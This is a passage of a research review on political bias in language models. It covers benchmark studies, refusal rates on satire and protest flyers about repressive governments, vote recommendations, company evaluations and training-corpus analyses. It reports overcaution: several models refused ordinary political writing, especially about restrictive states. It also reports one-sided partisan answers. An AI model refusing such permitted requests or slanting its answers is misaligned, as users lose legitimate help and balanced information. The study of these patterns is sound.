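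Without human answers for comparison, it is hard to tell whether models are reproducing a human habit, exaggerating it, or both. In a new test of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 80.5% of metaphors about time, but people have made that comparison since at least Heraclitus. A model that writes in favor of helping the homeless could likewise be reproducing or exaggerating a human tendency. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them. Anyone who wants a human baseline for IssueBench would face the same problem, and might do better to use essays written before ChatGPT existed.

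### Reluctance to criticize repressive governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) covers politics beyond the disputes between American parties. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026 by asking for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

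On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. All the requests were in English and came from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply. But the models differed widely, as the results for eight of the ten show.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
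| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Five of these models, from four companies, were much more reluctant to criticize the restrictive governments. The other three treated the two groups about equally. Google's two models behaved very differently from each other, so the company that made a model doesn't reliably predict its bias. The two DeepSeek models had roughly the same gap as Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, which suggests that Chinese models are not especially reluctant. However, this comparison combines all five restrictive places, and the result might be different for China alone.

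Refusing to write a flyer against a leader is also different from supporting the government. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping. But when asked whether to support leaders or institutions in the restrictive places, it answered no every time it gave an answer, usually citing human rights. Across all the models, answers were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. The models were also less likely to answer that there were good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones, often because protesting there could be dangerous. IssueBench's separate label for refusals is therefore useful, because counting refusals as favorable texts would have made Llama appear to support Xi.

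The Oversight Board does not claim to know why the models behave this way, and the laws themselves may not be the reason. Taiwan strongly protects free speech, but the models refused requests about it more often than requests about any other permissive place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Taiwan's president but wrote all five against Donald Trump.

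## Do newer models and other tests show the same pattern?

Models can resemble each other on an issue in three ways. They can lean in the same direction, as when nearly all of them write against the death penalty. They can lean equally strongly, so that they argue against it about as often and as firmly as each other. They can also tend to show both sides, or to leave one out.

The ten models tested in IssueBench, the last of them in July 2025, were alike in the direction of their bias, its strength, and their habit of balance. Tests of later models mostly support the similarity in direction, but they give much less support to the similarity in strength or balance.

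### What American readers noticed

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford had people judge the answers instead of a model, which may have its own slant. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). The raters compared answers head to head without knowing which model wrote each one. They made 180,126 ratings in total, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

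On 18 of the 30 questions, raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. The Democrats' ratings make it harder to explain the perceived slant by Republicans' own position, from which a centrist answer could look left-wing.

Raters saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. xAI's Grok models had the second-strongest slant, while those from Google and DeepSeek were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The team repeated the test on the major models available in late summer 2025. Hall reports in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that Grok now seemed the most left-wing, and that Gemini was the only major model raters did not see as noticeably left-leaning.

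The models could also differ on individual issues. The six largest IssueBench models had almost identical scores on the death penalty, but here raters saw an answer from Alibaba's Qwen as quite left-slanted, one from Gemini as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-slanted. Hall chose these single answers as illustrations, so they show that models can slant in opposite directions on the same issue, but not how often these three differ.

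Ratings measure how an answer looks to readers, and Hall acknowledges that people may see a correct statement as slanted and a false one as neutral. The raters also judged answers to direct questions, whereas IssueBench's prompts ask for essays, poems and speeches. Still, people and judge models have different weaknesses as raters, and both found that most models lean the same way.

### Thirty words per answer

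In June 2026, *The Washington Post* used the Westwood team's questions to test six newer models (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The newspaper sent the questions through the API, which programmers use to connect their own software to a model, so the results may not match what people see in the chatbot apps. It used a system prompt to instruct the models to write at most 30 words, at a ninth-grade level and not in the first person. A reporter then read each answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

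OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments once. It endorsed single-payer health care, higher taxes on the wealthy and the abolition of the electoral college. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the other 57%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%. Grok 4.3 produced more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than wholly right-leaning ones.

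No model in this test leaned right overall, but the strength of their leanings ranged from very weak to very strong. Small differences mean little here. The percentages are all consistent with 30 answers per model, and if that was the number, Claude's 43% and Grok's 40% differ by one answer.

The 30-word limit can't by itself explain one-sided answers, because Gemini fitted both sides into the same space nearly every time. But the limit probably does exaggerate the differences between models. Anthropic told the *Post* that Claude usually has more space for context, and a model with 30 words may have to choose between answering the question and describing the debate. A model that would normally put the other side in its third paragraph has no room for it. The scoring, on the other hand, can understate how one-sided answers are, because it counts an answer as giving both sides if it contains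 a position from each, even if it clearly favors one of them.

OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce the one-sided answers that the *Post* got from Gemini. Schaul doesn't report what either company tried. Chance probably doesn't explain a figure as high as 80%, because the *Post* asked each question five times and the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable. The companies might have used a different system prompt or allowed longer answers. The *Post* has published its code, so outsiders can check the findings.

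Gemini's balance also has a drawback. When asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, Gemini was the only model that offered an argument for conquest. Readers who want a balanced answer about the electoral college may not want one on this question.

### Denmark and three parliaments

American party politics could distort both of these tests, because "left-leaning" in the United States means close to one of two parties. European tests compare models with many parties.

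Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba in February and March 2026, around the time of a Danish election. They asked the models to take positions on statements from Danish candidate tests, which are questionnaires that match voters with politicians. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, all the models were at or left of the center, near parties such as the Social Democrats and The Alternative. Brandl says colleagues in Germany, Norway and the Netherlands have found the same.

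Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on motions that parliaments had already decided. They used 2,701 Dutch motions, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish, and removed the persuasive introductions to leave only the proposed action. Political scientists had already placed the parties on an economic and a cultural scale, so the team could learn how votes relate to those positions and place the models on the same scales. In all three countries, the models clustered tightly at the center or center-left, well away from the conservative and far-right parties. Their position on cultural issues varied more by country. In the Netherlands, they were much less progressive than the left-wing parties and closer to moderate Christian ones.

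This test's main strength is its size, which meant nobody had to pick a few dozen statements. The biggest problem is that most of the models are small and they include older ones such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the results are weak evidence about models in 2026. As on the Political Compass Test, near-random answers could place small models near the center. A model that tends to answer "for" will also appear closest to the parties that support the most motions.

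The shared direction therefore appears in several countries and with several methods on the left–right disputes of Western democracies. It is harder to find on disputes between countries. Alali and colleagues studied mostly international disputes and found that models often took opposing stances on several issues.

### Have chatbots moved with Washington?

The Trump administration has tried to limit federal purchases of language models to those that show "ideological neutrality", in an order against what it calls woke AI. Some observers feared that companies would respond by moving their models to the right. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tests seven chatbots for such a shift, using the Political Compass Test and a 16-question quiz from Pew Research Center. It uses the same wording as David Rozado's 2024 study so that the results can be compared.

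They found no meaningful move to the right among the mainstream chatbots except Grok. Grok shifted clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test, but Pew's quiz still classified it as an "establishment liberal". Brookings also cites a *New York Times* analysis in which more than half of Grok's answers moved to the right between the versions released in May and July 2025. Yet later that summer, Hall's raters found Grok the most left-wing of the major models. A developer may be able to change a model's answers on some questions without changing its general direction, or the tests may measure different things.

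The finding of no shift is based on fewer models than it seems, because Gemini consistently refused to answer and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, refused much more often than its predecessor. Such refusals may also make later questionnaire studies less informative, because the models that still answer aren't necessarily typical.

Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, shows how much the format matters. On the two quizzes, it gave conservative answers to almost every question and was the most conservative chatbot tested. In the *Post*'s test, half of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments, and it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed the model between the quizzes and the *Post*'s test, but Arya's quiz answers were already unstable, varying between attempts on 42.5% of the questions. Gab seems to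 have been more successful at teaching it to choose conservative options than to write conservative answers.

### IssueBench's method on models from 2026

The Swedish study by Bruinsma and colleagues is the closest thing to a new run of IssueBench. They collected answers from six models between July 30 and August 12, 2026. The table uses the same 50% rule as before. The last column shows how closely each model's average stances on the 107 issues correlate with those of the other five.

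| Model | Favorable | Neutral | Any clear tendency | Average correlation with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 52 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 49 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 70 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 53 | 0.79 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 7 | 77 | 84 | 0.77 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 59 | 0.63 |

The biggest change from IssueBench is in the share of issues that models treat neutrally. The ten models in IssueBench treated between 26% and 37% of the issues neutrally, while the six newer models in the Swedish study range from 8% for Grok to 72% for GPT. The languages, issues and judge models all differ, so we can't conclude that GPT has become more neutral since 2024. But each study gave all its models the same prompts, and the newer models differ far more from one another than the older ones did.

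The five models other than Grok, however, rank the proposals in much the same order and differ mainly in how strongly their texts lean. The average correlation among them is about 0.85. GPT wrote neutral texts on most issues but still correlates well with Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, because its texts lean a little on largely the same proposals where theirs lean a lot. Correlation ignores such differences in strength. If one model's score were exactly half of another's on every issue, their correlation would be 1.

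Grok ranks the proposals differently from the other five models, and the differences have a political pattern. It wrote mostly in favor of requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants. Its average score on that proposal was +1.22 on the scale from −2 to +2, while the other five averaged −0.03. It was also much more favorable than the others to banning burqas in public, deporting people for minor offenses and repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act.

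The other models' scores are a poor measure of their politics, though. On average, the other five wrote favorably about both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), two proposals that Bruinsma and colleagues treat as opposite in direction. They even leaned toward imprisoning children (+0.63). The Swedish prompts ask why the country should do something, and the models tended to supply reasons. The gap between two models on the same proposal is therefore informative, but it is weak evidence of whether either model is on the left.

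The comparison with parties has the same difficulty. The Social Democrats were the closest of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties to all six models, but they were still 1.45 to 1.52 points away on average. A model that wrote only neutral texts would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, because parties score −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each issue. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

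The 2026 models in the study usually took the side they were explicitly asked to take. When the prompt called a proposal a good idea, they wrote a favorable text 83–93% of the time on average, and when it called the proposal a bad idea, they wrote a critical one 97–99% of the time. These figures count both wholly one-sided texts and those that add a caveat, which is a more generous standard than IssueBench's compliance counts, where the two aren't combined. How often the models hedge is still unknown.

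### A model can be balanced in one test and one-sided in another

GPT gave the most one-sided answers in the *Post*'s test and the most balanced texts in the Swedish one. Vetto, a firm that evaluates AI models, also ranked models, using 54 scenarios. In each, a second model played the user in a conversation of 26 to 30 messages designed to push the tested model away from neutrality. A panel of four models then judged the replies against 11 criteria. The table compares the three tests. A higher figure means less balance in the *Post*'s test but more balance in the other two.

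| Company | 30-word answers with only left-leaning arguments | Swedish issues treated neutrally, of 107 | Long conversations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 77 (GPT Chat Latest) | 34% (GPT-5.5) |
| DeepSeek | 70% (V4 Pro) | 11 (V4 Pro) | no result |
| Anthropic | 43% (Opus 4.8) | 31 (Sonnet 4.6) | 57% (Opus 4.8) |
| xAI | 40% (Grok 4.3) | 9 (Grok 4.3) | 72% (Grok 4.3) |
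| Google | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 43 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 30% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Some of these disagreements could come from comparing different models by the same company. But Grok 4.3 was in all three tests, and it had the fewest neutral issues in Swedish and the best result in long conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most balanced model in the *Post*'s test but did worst in Vetto's.

The tests reward different behavior. To do well with the *Post*, a model has to mention the other side unprompted in a very short answer. To do well with Vetto, it has to hold its position while a user keeps pushing, which may be hard for a model that politely grants that every view has merit. In the Swedish test, it isn't clear that more neutral texts are better, because someone who asks why Sweden should adopt the euro may not want both sides.

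So it makes little sense to call one company's models balanced and another's biased without naming the task. The tests also don't support the idea that models share a habit of showing both sides, since even a single model doesn't do so consistently across tasks.

### Naming a candidate

The most striking difference between two models comes from a test on the US midterm elections. On October 21, 2026, a research group called Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in races for Congress and governor. Convovo named the race but not the candidates, demanded one name, and told the models not to hedge or list both sides without deciding. The models could search the web. Convovo asked each model about each of 479 races three times, which gave 1,437 answers per model. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a news report from Taiwan, takes its figures from Convovo's published data.

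| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Another candidate | 13 | 24 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |

Among the answers that named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. Among all answers, including refusals, the figures were 75% and 66%.

This can be consistent with the shared direction, because a vote recommendation differs from a stance in a piece of writing. A forced choice can turn a slight preference into near unanimity. Suppose a model's positions match the Democrat's on 55 of every 100 issues and the Republican's on 45, in every race. If it always recommends the candidate with more matches, it will recommend the Democrat every time, although its essays on those issues might look almost balanced. A candidate's party, record or character could also decide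 the recommendation. The Danish study found a similar mismatch. Its models were at or left of the center on the issues, but when they advised fictitious voters, they recommended the free-market Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, along with the left-wing Red–Green Alliance.

Web search adds another influence. A model's training ends well before polling day, so it has to find and choose web pages for anything current about a race (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026, *Inside AI’s election news diet*). Its recommendation may therefore reflect what the search engine returned as well as what it learned in training. Spektrum's *US-Zwischenwahlen* attributes the lean in Convovo's experiment to the models' selection of sources and topics. That selection can't be as simple as Grok reading only conservative news, at least not in general, because Grok relied heavily on *The New York Times* when Miyazaki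 and Thompson traced what five models read about the 2026 Senate races. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network, cited conservative outlets in the Brookings test but still came out as fairly liberal.

Convovo also tried the question without search, listing the candidates and their parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Since Convovo changed two things at once, we can't tell whether the missing search or the party labels caused Grok's refusals. Either way, Grok's support for Republicans depended on the setup. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the original question, and OpenAI said that the API test does not represent what people experience in ChatGPT. Grok's requests also included about 1,240 tokens (pieces of text) that Convovo had not written and could not see, so hidden instructions may have affected its answers.

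The result still matters because companies build products on these APIs, and some voters will use them. It also fits Grok's conservative answers on migration and gender in the Swedish study, which tested an earlier version and didn't force it to choose a candidate. Together, the two results make Grok the model most likely to be a real exception to the shared direction. But in the *Post*'s test, Grok 4.3 still gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Running IssueBench's neutral prompts on Grok 4.7 would show whether its essays have moved as far as its endorsements.

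### What the companies count as bias

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish measures of political bias, and each company's models do well on its own measures. The two companies measure different things, and neither measures quite the same thing as IssueBench.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative one. A grader model looks for five faults:

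- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the slant of the question
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for just one
- refusing to engage without a good reason

OpenAI's bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote don't score 0. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was rare on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity the most. OpenAI excluded answers that use web search.

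One-sided coverage is close to what IssueBench calls a default stance. But OpenAI's score combines it with four other faults and doesn't record whether a model leans left or right. A model that covered only the left-wing side of every topic could get the same score as one that alternated between left and right. The score is therefore useful for tracking how strongly OpenAI's models depart from the company's own standard, but it can't show whether they lean the same way as Claude or Gemini.

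OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT answers aren't about politics. If 6% were, roughly the share of American Claude conversations that touch on political or social issues, then fewer than about 0.2% of the political answers would show signs of bias, still far below the *Post*'s 80%. Real users ask milder questions and get longer answers, but some of the gap must come from the definitions, because the *Post* counted any answer that gave only one side.

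Anthropic's method uses pairs of requests that ask for the same kind of help on the same topic from opposing political sides, and the grader checks whether the model helps both users equally well. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests*. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) explains that, besides even-handedness, the method measures whether the model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses. *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* reports that in the November 2025 results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 94%, ahead of GPT-5 at 89% and Llama 4 at 66%.

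This is a good test of whether models make more concessions when they argue against their own default, as IssueBench found, but it doesn't measure the default itself. A model could oppose the death penalty whenever nobody specifies a side, yet write equally good essays for and against it on request. It would get a perfect score for even-handedness on that topic despite its issue bias. A high score for one Claude model is therefore compatible with the *Post*'s finding that a later one gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of short answers.

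Both companies used their own models as graders. Hall objects that a model may not detect a bias it shares, and reports that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a second round of grading by GPT-5 on 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. This check helps address the suspicion that Claude favors its own answers, but if the models share a lean, a second model may miss it too.

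Anthropic has reported political bias results for each of its models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025. According to Hall, the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the document that describes the model's tests and risks at release) covers even-handedness, opposing perspectives and refusals. Brookings complains that the companies' lack of transparency makes their tests hard to assess. This criticism applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, which released its test for others to use. Neither company reports which way its models lean by default on each issue, so their results can't show whether they lean the same way as other companies' models.

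## Can shared training text explain shared biases?

Competing companies pre-train their models largely on text from the same public web. If most pages about carbon emissions favor reducing them, every company's models will probably lean that way too, even if no company intended a bias or copied a competitor.

If shared training text explains shared biases, the corpora should contain more text on one side of contested issues than on the other, and corpora from different developers should lean the same way on the same issues. Base models should lean that way before post-training, and a model trained on different text should take different stances. The hypothesis explains a shared direction better than differences in strength. In the Swedish study, GPT was neutral on far more issues than Grok, although both developers could draw on the same web, so something else probably accounts for that gap.

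OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal very little about their corpora, so most of the evidence comes from smaller models whose developers publish theirs.

### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

The broadest count so far comes from *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* by Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025, revised in 2026 to cover newer models). They drew random samples from the pre-training corpora of OLMo 3 (Allen Institute for AI), Falcon 2 (Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi) and Pythia (EleutherAI). OLMo 3 has two corpora because its developers switched to the smaller and more carefully filtered Dolmino 3 for the last 10% of the computation. Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, labeled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. "Neutral" included everything without political content.

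| Corpus | Model | Documents sampled | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning per right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3 | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

Only about one document in twenty leaned left or right. Both kinds often covered the federal government, climate and relations with China. Left-leaning documents dealt more with minority rights, gender equality and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones more with taxes, Christianity, gun laws and the legal side of abortion.

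The labeling errors probably make the skew look smaller than it is. On 2,923 news articles that people had labeled, the two models together found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, often labeling the ones they missed as neutral. They also wrongly labeled roughly 140 articles as left-leaning and 120 as right-leaning, and adding similar numbers to both sides brings the ratio between them closer to one.

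However, the instructions defined left and right in American terms, and not always fairly. They listed "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one, although estate tax is the legal name. A neutral guide to inheritance law could have been labeled left-leaning for using it.

Ceron and colleagues therefore also counted documents by source, using 94 popular American news sites. In three of the corpora, 80% to 86% of the matching documents came from left-leaning sites. But 74 of the 94 sites, or 79%, were left-leaning to begin with, so this is weaker support than it seems. In the only manual count, which covered just 200 Dolma documents, 81 took only left-leaning positions and 64 took only right-leaning ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The team had picked those documents for their similarity to policy statements, so they don't represent the whole corpus.

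### Do the corpora agree issue by issue?

A general lean to the left would not explain why models share biases on particular issues, so Ceron and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini judge whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies. A corpus's score on a policy is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their total. A score of +0.5 means three supporting documents for every opposing one. The table gives the counts and the scores calculated from them for the two corpora whose developers did the least filtering.

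| Policy | RefinedWeb: support / oppose | RefinedWeb: score | The Pile: support / oppose | The Pile: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 839 / 217 | +0.59 | 1,061 / 313 | +0.54 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 2,044 / 641 | +0.52 | 2,697 / 887 | +0.51 |
| Larger welfare state | 658 / 310 | +0.36 | 971 / 447 | +0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 / 307 | +0.21 | 792 / 559 | +0.17 |
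| Restrictive migration policy | 234 / 280 | −0.09 | 459 / 533 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | 705 / 919 | −0.13 | 1,140 / 1,568 | −0.16 |
| Budget restraint | 287 / 689 | −0.41 | 378 / 1,046 | −0.47 |
| Free-market economic policy | 397 / 1,153 | −0.49 | 611 / 1,680 | −0.47 |

The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.997. Both corpora correlate less strongly with OLMo 3's, at 0.93 to 0.96, and the average over all six pairs is 0.96. All four corpora lean the same way on every policy, but the strength of the lean differs clearly on foreign policy and free markets.

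This agreement would be unsurprising if the developers had used the same datasets, as they often do. OLMo 3 and another open model, SmolLM3, share seven datasets. Ceron and colleagues chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia because their corpora overlap as little as possible. These separately assembled corpora still agree, most likely because the web itself contains more text on one side of an issue. Filtering the text differently doesn't seem to change which side has more.

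The corpora can still contain many of the same pages, because two developers who copy the web separately will both find the same newspaper article. This overlap is consistent with the hypothesis that the web is the common source, but it makes the corpora more like repeated polls of one population than polls of independent populations. They also don't show what people in general think, because some groups write far more than others and the samples contain only English.

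The counts fit some of the biases that IssueBench found. Models favor reducing carbon emissions, and documents supporting environmental protection outnumber opposing ones by more than three to one. Models also favor gender-inclusive language, and the ratio for liberal society is about three to one. The fit is poorer for the death penalty. All six of the largest IssueBench models leaned clearly against it, but only 57% of the RefinedWeb documents that took a side on law and order were opposed. That category also covers policing and surveillance, so the share for the death penalty alone could be quite different. The counts cover only eight broad policies, which is too few to explain biases on 212 issues.

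### Do models follow their own corpora?

To measure the models' stances, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from European voting advice websites, such as one about making childcare free for at least three days a week. They worded each statement six ways, combined each wording with each of 12 sets of instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for 2,160 answers per statement. They could then compare each model's average stances on the eight policies with the scores of its corpus.

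| Model | Training text | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

Ceron and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.88, but that also includes three comparisons with post-training data, which is even more left-leaning. The four pairs in the table average 0.84. Pythia's result is not statistically significant, because the model gave many invalid answers.

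A model and a corpus can correlate highly here just because both lean left. The left generally supports four of the eight policies and opposes the other four, so any model that leans left will tend to score above zero on welfare and below zero on budget restraint. A hypothetical model that leaned left by the same amount on all eight policies, regardless of its training text, would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, higher than Falcon 2's. So these figures are good evidence that models and corpora lean in the same general direction, but weak evidence that a model leans further on the issues where its corpus does.

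The agreement between corpora is less vulnerable to this objection. If we count every left-leaning score as positive, so that only the strength of the lean varies, the correlation between RefinedWeb and the Pile is still 0.98.

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) looked at narrower issues, using 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and lethal injection. For each case, they searched five public corpora for relevant documents and had Llama-3-70B score how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. They then asked eight older models whether they agreed with the decision. For two versions of the first OLMo model, the answers had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with the scores for Dolma, the corpus both versions were trained on. Squaring these gives 0.32 and 0.40, so the corpus accounts for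 perhaps a third of the variation in the answers.

Most of the models didn't significantly match Democratic survey respondents, so a general left-wing lean probably doesn't explain why they matched the corpora. But six of the eight models, including GPT-4o, also correlated with three corpora whether or not their developers were known to have used them. The shared-web hypothesis predicts this because it implies that large web corpora are similar. The result also means that a correlation can't show that a model got its stances from its own corpus.

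Both teams used language models to label the documents. If those labelers have the same biases as the models under study, they could make corpora and models look more alike than they are. Llama-3-70B scored the documents for a comparison in which it was also one of the eight models studied. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) found that models labeling political statements judge them partly by which party they come from. Comparisons with human labels reduce this problem but don't remove it. GPT-5.4 mini had a macro F1 of 0.81 on the 200 hand-labeled documents, but the two human labelers agreed only moderately with each other, especially on budget restraint. Llama-3-70B's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human scores on 80 documents.

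### Is the lean there before post-training?

OLMo 3's base model leaned in the same direction as its post-trained versions on all eight policies. This fits the hypothesis that shared training text explains shared biases, but the signal was weak. OLMo 3's base model and Falcon 2 each had no statistically clear stance on two policies, and Pythia had none on four. Pythia also leaned slightly toward restricting migration, although its training corpus leaned the other way.

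*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, reports that three base models gave near-centrist answers to survey questions, while their post-trained versions gave answers close to those of strong Democrats. This may be compatible with the earlier result, because base models are bad at answering questionnaires, and near-random answers look moderate.

One way around this problem is to skip questions and compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Most came from OLMo 2 and Pythia. The paired sentences differ only in a stereotype, as in "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". A model counts as biased on this test if it gives the stereotyped version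 the higher probability in more than half of the pairs.

In the smallest OLMo 2 model, this bias grew fastest during the first 7% of pre-training, at about the same time as the model's general language ability. The bias then changed little, even during post-training. Yahia and colleagues also measured how often the words in each sentence occur together in the corpus, compared with chance. Models preferred the stereotyped sentence more strongly when its words occurred together more often relative to chance, and this relationship appeared within the first 2,000 training steps.

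They also compared 25 models that other researchers had trained from scratch on different mixtures of text, with all other settings the same. The overall patterns of bias were similar. For example, scores on one of the two tests ranged only from 61.0% to 63.5% across five mixtures of two corpora, Dolma 1.7 and DCLM. But particular biases changed with the text. Removing Reddit brought gender bias closer to neutral on both tests, but moved racial bias in one direction on one test and the opposite direction on the other.

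These are social biases, though, not issue biases. A model can learn a stereotype from pairs of words that often occur together, such as a nationality and "lazy". Pages for and against the death penalty contain many of the same words, so a model has to learn more than word pairs to favor one side. Stances on public issues may therefore appear later in training, and post-training may change them more easily. We can't infer from the 7% figure when a model starts to oppose the death penalty.

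### What happens when researchers change the text

Unlike correlations, experiments can show whether training text causes bias. Feng, Park and colleagues reported an early one in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They continued the pre-training of two models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit, then gave the models the Political Compass Test. Left-leaning text generally moved the models toward the left-libertarian side, and right-leaning text toward the right-authoritarian side. The largest shift was in RoBERTa after it trained on left-leaning Reddit posts, when its social score went from 2.97 (authoritarian) to −3.03 (libertarian).

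Most of the other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.6 points on the 20-point scale, and news text moved it by 0.64. Training for longer or on more partisan text didn't produce extreme models. RoBERTa fills in missing words and can't write an essay, so the researchers had it complete the sentence "I ___ with this statement" and checked whether the most likely words meant agreement.

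The models in IssueBench have similar biases, but those that Feng and colleagues tested before any extra training fell in all four quadrants of the political compass. Models related to BERT were more authoritarian than GPT models. Feng and colleagues suggest that this may be because much of BERT's training text came from books, while later developers relied more on the web. If so, models began to lean alike as their developers moved to the same source. This evidence is only suggestive, because models this weak answer questionnaires unreliably.

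Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, ran a more relevant experiment in which the models also went through post-training. They first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large public web corpus, for passages that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted, and found 3.1 million matching documents. These made up 1.64% of the documents searched, but between 3% and 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread to other parts of the web.

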